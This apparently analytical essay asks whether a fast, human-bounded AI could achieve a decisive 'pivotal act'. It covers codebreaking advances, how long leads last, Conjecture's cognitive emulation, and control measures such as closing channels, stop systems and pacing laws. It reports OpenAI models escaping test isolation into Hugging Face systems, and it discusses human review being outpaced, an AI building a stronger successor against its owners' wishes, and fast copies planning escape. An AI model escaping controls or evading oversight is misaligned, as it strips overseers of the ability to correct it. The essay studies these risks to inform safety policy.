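A looser check would allow more interesting questions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The NP genie*, imagines a genie that answers only by pointing to evidence that convinces any competent person. Aaronson would ask it which new physics present-day experiments could confirm, or where the missing Malaysian airliner is. A commenter, Noah Stephens-Davidowitz, replied that people are poor checkers. Someone who asks for a plan to stop climate change would get one that sounds good to people but may not work.

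### From a checked answer to a pivotal act

*Pivotal acts using an unaligned AGI?* rates what its oracle could do. The last column lists steps that would still happen outside the computer.

| Use | Rating | What remains to do |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs, programs, chip designs, exploits, codebreaking | Pretty clearly possible, probably not pivotal | Manufacture, installation, intercepting messages and acting on them |
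| More capable AI | Probably possible, not pivotal | Training runs |
| AI whose workings people can understand | Unclear if possible, maybe pivotal | Training runs, and getting other developers to use it |
| Nanotechnology | Unclear if possible, clearly pivotal | Building the first machines, spreading them, and facing the political response |

*Pivotal acts from Math AIs* tries to turn the uses in the first row into a plan. Its AI would write machine-readable proofs and solve formally defined problems in computer science. The owners would use it to earn at least $100 billion, then set up a private or multinational intelligence agency to watch for dangerous AI research, and then win support for an international ban.

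High-frequency trading wouldn't raise the money quickly. Its speed races are worth around $5 billion a year worldwide, so a firm that won every one would need 20 years. Better algorithms, materials and reactor designs could earn more, but their owners would have to find customers, and factories would have to make the products. In any case, money is probably not the scarcest resource. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, notes that Anthropic's stock-market flotation was the biggest in history, and nobody has yet used such sums to secure a ban on dangerous research. A commenter on the plan also thought the money was more likely to come from a billionaire or a government than from the AI.

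The new intelligence agency is the most plausible part of the plan. According to the plan, the NSA spends $10 billion a year and the CIA $15 billion, so $100 billion would pay for both for four years. An AI that broke ciphers and found exploits could make a new agency unusually effective. But somebody would still have to collect the encrypted messages, and knowing that a laboratory is training a dangerous AI isn't enough to stop the training.

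Stopping it depends on the ban, which according to the plan has received much less thought. The ban would need governments to agree, inspect data centres and control the sale of powerful chips. None of this work is digital-only, so an AI that thought a thousand times as fast would still have to wait for parliaments to vote.

The owners could try to avoid the politics by using the exploits for sabotage, the route with the fewest physical steps. To be decisive, though, sabotage would have to reach nearly every competitor and do lasting damage. The Stuxnet worm destroyed perhaps a tenth of Iran's uranium centrifuges. The PaperCut attacker entered at least 440 systems but took full control of only 12 organisations' networks. An AI company with wiped computers could restore its work from offline backups, and it would still have its chips. Governments would also treat the sabotage as a crime or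 an act of war.

Nanotechnology could be strategically decisive, for instance by destroying the world's AI chips. But people would first have to write an exact mathematical specification of machines that nobody has built, which would be difficult. Even if they did, and the AI found a design, a laboratory would still have to make the first machine with ordinary equipment. Because this route depends on physical machines, it doesn't show that digital work alone can be decisive.

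### What the Riemann proof changed

Alice's example came true on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis written with Claude. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Romero adds that it passed several independent checks and that Alpöge gave up on a readable version after 250,000 pages. This is close to the dialogue's box, because people chose the theorem beforehand and rely on a checker instead of reading the argument. But it is a more generous test of usefulness, since anyone can study the proof, whereas Alice's box lets out a single bit.

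Two weeks later, no government or company was known to have changed its plans because the hypothesis is true. That is a short time, and mathematicians may find uses for the proof in the coming years. But there is good reason to expect little to change, because most experts already believed the hypothesis. In the discussion of the genie, Aaronson said that looking for a counterexample would waste a question. A codebreaker whose method works only if the hypothesis is true can try the method without waiting for a proof.

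Theorems about codebreaking itself can be just as harmless. RSA, a widely used form of encryption, is secure only as long as nobody can factor the product of two very large primes. In November rumours spread that AI had cracked it. BigGo Finance's *Rumors Swirl That AI Has Cracked RSA* (2026) traces them partly to six AI-written papers from Google. According to Charles Guillemet, chief technology officer of the security company Ledger, the papers prove how long the best known factoring method takes, which people had previously had to assume, but don't make the method faster.

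The mathematician Marcus du Sautoy told the Chinese news site The Paper that a factoring method could count as efficient in theory and still be far too slow to use. A method that took *n*² steps for an *n*-bit key would need about four million steps for a 2,048-bit key, but one that took *n*^10 steps would need 41 million years on a computer that did a billion billion steps a second.

### Discoveries that affect security

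Other results in 2026 did reduce the work needed for attacks. Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with human cryptographers, found two weaknesses in RSA with 1,024-bit keys, an old size that some systems still use. Kovacs (2026), in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack*, reports that one reduces the work needed to forge a digital signature and the other reduces the work needed to factor keys. Keys of 2,048 bits or more remain secure. Antipov (2026), in *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки. ИИ испытал границы RSA*, reports a 3.5-fold saving in computing and says that one forgery takes four billion requests. At a thousand requests a second, this would take about 46 days, and the owner of the system under attack might notice. These findings are a good reason to retire old keys, but they don't give anyone control over anything important.

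A larger discovery is still mostly secret. On 2 December the NSA and two other American government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat, but the NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to *post-quantum cryptography*, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. Eight technology companies backed the advice the same day. The next day, NIST (2026) said that organisations should "aggressively accelerate" the move.

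None of them said which methods were affected. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, reports hearing from a reliable source that somebody had broken P-256, the elliptic curve whose seed Claude had traced in October. Schneier warns that cryptographers call a method broken once it is weaker than they expected, even if nobody can use the attack. The best public attack on P-256 takes about 2^128 steps. A new attack that took 2^100 steps would be 268 million times as fast but still need 40,000 years on the computer in the previous example.

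The proof of the Riemann hypothesis itself changed no plans, while a discovery that hardly anyone has seen led governments and some of the world's largest companies to act within days. The proof may still have had an indirect effect. The NSA begins its statement with the newest models' ability to solve previously unsolved mathematical problems and says that this ability has implications for security. Officials seem to have cared about the theorems mainly as evidence of what else the models could do.

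This supports the rating of codebreaking as possible but probably not pivotal, though it isn't a full test because the companies told the government. A company or agency that kept a working attack secret could read its rivals' messages for years, which is the strongest case for codebreaking as a source of power. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that outsiders can't tell whether the NSA already knew of these weaknesses. A secret attack might give one side a large advantage, but it would not by itself make advanced AI less dangerous.

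### How long a lead lasts

Such an advantage lasts only until rivals catch up. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography* that OpenAI and Anthropic had both made undisclosed advances. Both had also refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis in the same month. OpenAI has since told its researchers to stop working on cryptography, but Schneier expects that to help for only a few months, until models that anyone can download are equally capable.

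Leads can be even shorter when a rival needs no new idea. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) describes two factoring records set 16 days apart in September, first for a 260-digit number and then for a 270-digit one. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) explains that Stephen Weis factored the larger number by using Claude to adapt existing software to graphics chips, which then did about 30 chip-years of work in ten days. That takes about 1,100 chips, so anyone with as many could have done the same. Nobody was trying to protect a lead, though, and a lead based on a secret method would probably last longer than one based on a published record.

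Faster thinking makes a lead more valuable but doesn't make it last longer. If a company is six months ahead and its AI thinks 50 times as fast as a person, each copy of the AI can do 25 years of thinking before rivals catch up. If the company's plan also needs five months of building things and persuading people, it can still finish in time. But if the plan needs a treaty that takes two years to negotiate, the lead will run out 18 months before the treaty is done, however fast the AI thinks.

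A lead might also grow if the AI speeds up AI research. Suppose the leader is six months ahead when its AI doubles the pace of its research. Six months later, a rival reaches the same stage and doubles its own pace. By then the leader has made a year's progress at the old pace, which the rival can now make in six months. The leader is therefore still six months ahead, though the gap in ability has doubled. The leader can extend its lead in time only if the rival lacks something else, such as compute.

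### What a human-bounded AI could add

*Summary of “AGI Ruin”* reports that Yudkowsky doesn't believe in weak pivotal acts, meaning pivotal acts by an AI too weak to be dangerous. This argument is harder to make about a human-bounded AI than about a single weak AI, because a human-bounded AI could do an enormous amount of work of ordinary quality.

An AI confined to digital work could write programs together with proofs that they meet their specifications. The strongest argument for this, from *Provably safe systems* (2023), is that anyone can check such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it. The paper also argues that hostile AIs will very likely find whatever flaws remain in systems without a proof. A human-bounded AI should write formal proofs about as well as today's models do. But a proof covers only what its specification mentions, owners would have to install the new programs,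 and a careless developer could still train a dangerous AI on other machines. To prevent that, governments would have to control which programs powerful chips can run.

Cyber defence could protect a lead. A commenter on *Pivotal acts from Math AIs* warned that anyone who earned $100 billion with an AI should expect many attempts to steal it, and a company whose model is stolen immediately loses its lead. A human-bounded AI could find and repair flaws in the company's own systems, where the company can install patches without waiting for others. Cyber defence couldn't stop a rival from making the same discovery independently.

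AI research, especially on alignment, is the most promising route to a strategically decisive result. Bob complained that the box couldn't think up theorems, but a human-bounded AI could, at least as well as a human researcher. In a six-month lead, a thousand copies running at 50 times human speed would do 25,000 researcher-years of thinking, as much as a field of 500 people would do in 50 years. The real gain would be much smaller, because copies would repeat each other's ideas and experiments would wait for compute. Still, if alignment needs an idea that good researchers could eventually find by thinking, the copies might find it in time.

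The result would be pivotal only if other developers also used it. A cheap method that made AI more useful as well as safer might spread by itself. An expensive one would need laws, so the speed of politics would again limit how fast it spread.

### Is a pivotal act the right standard?

Alice says that the box could advance mathematics, and Bob replies that this would add one more contribution to a big pool. Adding to that pool may still be worthwhile, depending partly on how many groups will build dangerous AI. Suppose that each group has an independent 5 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, and that better security and alignment research would halve that chance.

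| Number of builders | Chance of catastrophe at 5 percent each | At 2.5 percent each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 percent | 2.5 percent |
| 5 | 23 percent | 12 percent |
| 50 | 92 percent | 72 percent |

Halving the risk from each builder roughly halves the total risk if there are five builders, but with fifty, catastrophe remains likely unless something limits the number of builders or removes nearly all of the risk. Yudkowsky expects a world like the one in the last row, with a much higher risk per builder, so he concludes that a pivotal act is needed. Someone who expects few builders, or expects governments to restrict them after early warnings, has good reason to value smaller improvements, which might also allow more time for political steps that no AI can speed up.

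Cryptography offers an example of such an improvement. In July, Claude attacked HAWK, a signature scheme that had survived two years of expert review. Birch (2026) reports in *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* that the attack cut the work of breaking HAWK's smallest test version from about 2^64 steps to 2^38, a factor of about 67 million. The designers confirmed the result and withdrew HAWK before it could become a standard. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks this is the best time for AI to get good at breaking ciphers, because the world is still choosing the next generation of them.

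The improvement also has drawbacks. Soghoian fears that a rushed replacement of the world's encryption will be expensive and take important systems down. Schneier was surprised that the NSA recommended the post-quantum methods, since experts have studied them for less time and AI may find weaknesses in them too. NIST says it has examined the research Anthropic reported and remains confident in its post-quantum standards.

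## Does this concentration of speed make human-bounded AI safer or more dangerous?

A human-bounded AI is probably safer than an equally fast AI with no limit on the quality of its thinking, because a specialist with enough time could follow all of its reasoning. It is probably still more dangerous than the same AI running at human speed, because it would produce more reasoning than any specialist had time to follow. Extra speed matters most in digital work, so the danger depends on how digital work can go wrong and how quickly people can stop it.

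### Reasons for reassurance

The proof checker Lean rejects invalid steps at machine speed, whether the author is careless or hostile. An AI that writes only formal proofs therefore can't overwhelm people with results they don't trust, though someone still has to read what each theorem states. For this reason, even the sceptic in Yudkowsky's dialogue accepted that a box that only certifies theorems might be safe.

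Checks in other fields are weaker. A calendar app could pass every test and still send its users' appointments to a stranger if no test covered that. Benchmarks for AI models have the same gap. Nobody knows how to write a program that accepts honest persuasion and rejects manipulation. A fact-checker might catch false claims, but a message containing only true facts can mislead by leaving others out.

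Easy checking also helps attackers, who can test their exploits.

It is also reassuring that an AI without a body can act only through channels such as an internet connection, a payment system or a screen that somebody reads. If people close a channel, thinking faster doesn't reopen it. An AI can still do mathematics with little more than a library and a proof checker, and look for flaws in a copy of a program without an outside connection. But trading requires live prices and persuasion requires an audience, so closing those channels stops both.

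Closing a channel can also fail. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes how its models got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests of their hacking ability. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and, without being told to target it, into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards for the tests, so the incident doesn't show how they would behave in ordinary use. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network as saying that the escape involved a previously unknown flaw. Human specialists find new flaws too, so limiting an AI to human quality wouldn't rule out a similar escape. At fifty times human speed, a week of trying would equal almost a year of a specialist's work.

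Finally, physical work takes time. If an AI designs a dangerous machine in an afternoon, somebody has to order the parts and build it, which gives suppliers and inspectors weeks or months to notice. These delays make AI both less useful and less dangerous in fields like construction and medicine. They offer little protection against cyber attacks, as the PaperCut attacker showed by entering eleven organisations in 26 seconds. AI research falls in between, because a large training run takes weeks and needs chips that inspectors could find.

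| Field | Can a machine check the result? | Can the work continue with outside channels closed? | Do physical delays give people time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Completely, for formal proofs | Yes | Seldom needed |
| Software | Partly | Yes, until release | Very little after release |
| AI research | Partly | Yes | Some, during training runs |
| Cyber attack | Yes, but this helps the attacker | Only the search for flaws | No |
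| Trading | No | No | No |
| Persuasion | No | No | No, though people read slowly |
| Machine design | Partly | Yes | Yes |

### Reasons for concern

When a task needs no deliveries, experiments or permission, an AI can do useful work quickly, but it can also do harm quickly, through a mistake or an attack. A faulty software update can reach every customer on the same day, while an accident at a chemical plant damages only that plant. An average speedup across the economy would therefore understate the danger, because the largest speedups occur where harm can spread fastest.

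Human review is likely to fall behind first. An AI running at fifty times human speed does fifty hours of human work every hour. If checking work takes a tenth as long as doing it, each copy needs five reviewers working around the clock. A thousand copies need 5,000 reviewers on duty, which requires about 21,000 people working 40-hour weeks. Human reviewers at the customer-support company fell behind when each developer's output only doubled.

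A company can have other copies of the AI do the reviewing, but then people depend on one AI to judge another. Reading a model's reasoning may also become less informative. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. The finding is about today's models, not human-bounded ones, but it means developers can't assume that a model's reasoning will be understandable without deliberate effort.

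A fast AI could also help to build an AI without its limits. People have already built systems that outperform them, such as Stockfish, whose programmers can't beat it at chess. A human-bounded AI with the abilities of a good AI researcher could presumably design a system that thinks better than it does, whether its owners asked for one or it pursued the project against their wishes. The limit on the original AI would not protect anyone from that successor. If AI research then ran at ten times the usual pace, which is within the range that Forethought's interviewees guessed, a successor that would have taken people five years to build would take six months.

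### Many ordinary thoughts

Limiting the quality of an AI's thoughts to human level doesn't limit what it can achieve with a very large number of them. Reading private messages, for example, takes only ordinary ability. If a government wanted to read every message in a country of 50 million people who each send 20 a day, it would need about 350,000 people reading for eight hours a day, at ten seconds a message. About 2,300 copies of an AI could do the same work by running day and night at fifty times human speed.

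A government that wanted to read its country's messages without AI would need hundreds of thousands of people, and some of them would refuse, complain or tell a journalist. A government with AI could do without them, which removes that safeguard. A commenter on *Cognitive Emulation*, Conjecture's proposal posted on the forum LessWrong, suggested turning the idea into a simple law that an AI may not do anything you couldn't pay an employee to do. That law would still let an AI read the country's messages, because it restricts the kind of work and not the amount.

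The limit may also be less stable than it sounds. Another commenter pointed out that nobody knows the upper limits of human thinking, and that people were bad at arithmetic until they invented a number system in which a digit's position determines its value. A fast AI could invent similar methods and teach them to its copies. After the equivalent of several centuries, it might use techniques that no living person knew, though a person could have learned each one.

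But the human bound still has some value. It should exclude ideas that people could never reach, so after an accident, investigators with several months could read the records and understand what the AI did. They might never manage that with a much more intelligent system.

### Conjecture's design rules

Conjecture wants to restrict how an AI works as well as how clever it is. Its *Cognitive Emulation* (2023) describes the goal as systems that are "good at chess for the same reasons humans are good at chess". It calls computation that works for reasons nobody understands "Magic", and proposes minimising it and tracking where it remains. Conjecture also offers a test, which is that replacing the people in an arrangement with these systems should not break it or drastically change its behaviour.

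Conjecture's *An introduction to Cognitive Emulation* (2023) turns this into four things to avoid:

- scaling up a model without a cap
- autonomous agents, or swarms of them
- large systems whose workings nobody can inspect
- training a system to perform a whole task by a process its developers don't understand

Conjecture would replace autonomous agents with a human-supervised system that builds a separate module for each human-level task. A later plan, *A Roadmap for Cognitive Software and A Humanist Future of AI* (Leahy and Alfour, 2024), lists three points at which people can step in. They can read a program before it runs, watch and pause it while it runs, or study the record afterwards.

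None of these rules is about speed, but they would reduce it. The table is for a job that needs 100 hours of human thinking, split into 200 half-hour steps. An AI fifty times as fast does the thinking in two hours, and each approval takes a person three minutes.

| What people do | Total time | Speedup |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2 hours | 50 times |
| Approve every twentieth step | 2.5 hours | 40 times |
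| Read the plan for an hour before the run | 3 hours | 33 times |
| Approve every step | 12 hours | 8 times |
| Read the full record for 20 hours afterwards | 22 hours | 4.5 times |

These figures assume the reviewer is always available, and a reviewer who goes home at night would add more delay. Watching the program while it runs adds no time unless someone pauses it, but the AI would do half an hour's thinking every 36 seconds, which is too fast for anyone to follow closely.

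The rules slow an AI much less when people can reuse what they have already checked. If a reviewer spends ten hours on a program that then runs a thousand times, the review averages 36 seconds per run. Conjecture's software also runs checked programs in parallel, so the rule against swarms seems to allow many copies of a program and forbid only many agents that decide for themselves what to do. A human-bounded AI built this way could process invoices at nearly full speed, but it would lose most of its speed in research, where almost every step is new. Formal proof might be an exception, since Lean can replace most of the human checking.

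Keeping a library of checked programs in order is also difficult. Leahy and Alfour give the example of Voyager, in which GPT-4 learned to play Minecraft by writing short programs and reusing them. Some were sensible, such as one for making a chest, but others were clumsy special cases, such as one for catching exactly five fish and a second version of a program for mining exactly five pieces of coal. People can read each program, but an AI adding them at fifty times human speed could soon produce more than anyone can keep track of. Leahy and Alfour regard preventing this as the key problem for that stage of their plan.

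### Critics of cognitive emulation

One commenter on *Cognitive Emulation* described a dilemma about speed. A single human-level AI running at human speed does nothing its owner couldn't get by hiring someone. A thousand copies running at a thousand times human speed do as much thinking as a million people, but the commenter considered this a completely different AI system, which Conjecture would have to align as a whole.

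Many cases fall between those two, however. Ten copies running at fifty times human speed do the thinking of 500 people. People have long experience of managing organisations of that size, but none of managing one that gets through a year's work in a week.

Another commenter worried that fast copies could form a kind of civilisation with thousands of years to plan an escape. A thousand years of planning would take twenty years at fifty times human speed, and one year at a thousand times. The commenter added that the copies would still be less dangerous than other kinds of AI if they kept something close to human values. Someone else replied that Conjecture's argument depends on people being able to contain the system, not on the system having human values. Containment may also fail, since one person can learn mental tricks that another can't follow.

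Conjecture concedes part of this in a footnote, where it denies that human minds would stay reliable through 100,000 years of improving themselves. Its case relies on people knowing fairly well how humans behave in ordinary conditions. A fast AI leaves those conditions sooner. After two years at fifty times human speed, it has a century of experience, more than nearly any human. One commenter's reply to a different objection suggests a remedy, in which owners erase the AI's memory, restore an earlier version and rerun it through thousands of tests. This would keep the AI within familiar conditions but discard what it had learned.

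Thinking like a human may not make an AI easy to understand either. A chess player rated about 1,400 commented that good moves mostly come from an intuition that nobody can fully explain, and studies of grandmasters suggest the same. An AI that was good at chess for human reasons might contain a lot of what Conjecture calls Magic. Conjecture acknowledges that much human intuition is not yet understood, and aims to reduce Magic rather than eliminate it.

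Conjecture also argues that society has a lot of experience making human-level systems safe and beneficial. A commenter objected that society can't even stop companies from racing to build dangerous AI. Another replied that food and medicine are much safer than in Victorian times. Both have a point, but food safety improved over decades of scandals, laws and inspections, and manufacturers couldn't change their recipes fifty times as fast as inspectors could test them.

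The most practical objection is that cognitive emulation will arrive too late. One commenter thought the approach was good but expected it to take 10 to 15 years, and thought ordinary methods would produce catastrophically dangerous AI within about five. Governments, in the commenter's view, would need to give it more time. Conjecture agrees that its route is slower. In December 2024 Leahy and Alfour placed cognitive emulation last among five phases of work, and the leading models of 2026 are still the kind of system Conjecture wants to avoid.

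Conjecture's stated aim is to replace the risk that an AI pursues its own goals with the risk that people misuse it. Even if Conjecture succeeded, a malicious or negligent user could still cause a disaster, as *Cognitive Emulation* says. For example, a fast, obedient AI would be very useful to a government that wanted to read everyone's messages.

### Keeping an AI out of one field

Developers can also try to keep an AI out of the fields where speed is most dangerous. The Chinese company Moonshot tried this by removing material about cyber attacks from the training of its model Kimi K3.1 Pro. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so the removal cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement. Much of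 the skill probably comes from programming ability, which Moonshot did not want to remove.

The change doubled the model's failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 percent, but an attacker who can test an exploit can also try again. If failures were independent, at least one of two attempts, each with an 81 percent chance of success, would succeed 96 percent of the time. Real failures tend to repeat, so a second attempt would help less than that, but a fast attacker can make many attempts.

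A human-bounded AI would face the same difficulty, because hacking well enough to do damage is within human ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, placed a model in the company's "Critical" category for hacking. With the right tools and access, such a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The best human specialists also find flaws in well-protected systems, but much more slowly.

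Removing a skill from a model also takes it away from defenders. OpenAI argues that defenders currently have a "defender's window", a short period in which AI may give them an advantage, and wants them to have advanced models while it lasts. A developer could instead keep the skill and restrict who may use it, but this wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download.

### Closing channels and stopping quickly

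After a series of incidents, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it would no longer let its most advanced models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) adds that training stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. The company also built a central system for stopping models across its research computers. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. If the system fails, the models' output stops too.

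At fifty times human speed, one copy could do 29 minutes of thinking in those 35 seconds. That is little time to plan something new but a long time to carry out an existing plan, as the PaperCut attacker's first 26 seconds showed.

The decision to intervene can take much longer. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that when monitoring raises an alert, staff have 30 minutes to confirm that it is a false alarm, or the process stops. In that time, a fast copy could do 25 hours of thinking, and the PaperCut campaign, at the average rate of its first hour, would have reached about 39 organisations.

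Stopping by default is nevertheless a sensible rule for a fast AI. If staff are slow or unsure, their delay wastes computing time instead of prolonging the danger. A shorter deadline would reduce the danger further but interrupt more harmless work. According to eWeek, the new controls already add substantial overhead.

These measures work mainly while a model is inside the company. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* lists separate safeguards for use by staff and by the public. Customers want agents that can reach websites, email and other companies' software, so closing every channel would remove much of what they pay for. OpenAI also can't stop a model that runs on someone else's computers, such as the DeepSeek model that the PaperCut attacker used.

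### A speed limit for AI research

Another approach lets AI work quickly in general but slows its use in building more powerful AI. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes a law with such limits, under which a company that had trained a much stronger model would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Anthropic already applies a 14-day wait to itself, according to *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (Parekh, 2026).

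The wait works because it adds a step that faster thinking can't shorten. However fast its AI researchers were, a company could go through at most six such generations of models a year with a 60-day wait, four with a 90-day wait, and 26 with a 14-day wait. Like the time needed to build a chip factory, a fixed wait stops the gaps between improvements from shrinking towards zero. It also gives people a predictable period to test each model. But it doesn't limit how much better each generation can be, and older models could continue the research in the meantime.

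For human-bounded AI, much would depend on what counts as "much stronger". If a company ran an existing model ten times as fast, or ran ten times as many copies, the quality of the model's thinking might not change. A law that measured only quality would then allow a large increase in AI research without any wait. To cover that increase, the law would also have to measure the total amount of thinking.

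*Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes the plan's reception outside Anthropic as chilly, though OpenAI had also called for pacing in October. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture" (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026), meaning that an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often at the expense of smaller competitors. Amodei's plan would also require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside companies, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The objection is weaker against the wait, which would mainly delay companies that already have the strongest models.

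Rivals outside the law's reach are a harder problem. Amodei wants the United States to coordinate with China on safety while keeping its controls on chip exports, but neither country has yet agreed to a wait. A rival that ignored a 90-day wait could gain three months with each generation of models, so a company six months ahead could lose its lead after two generations.
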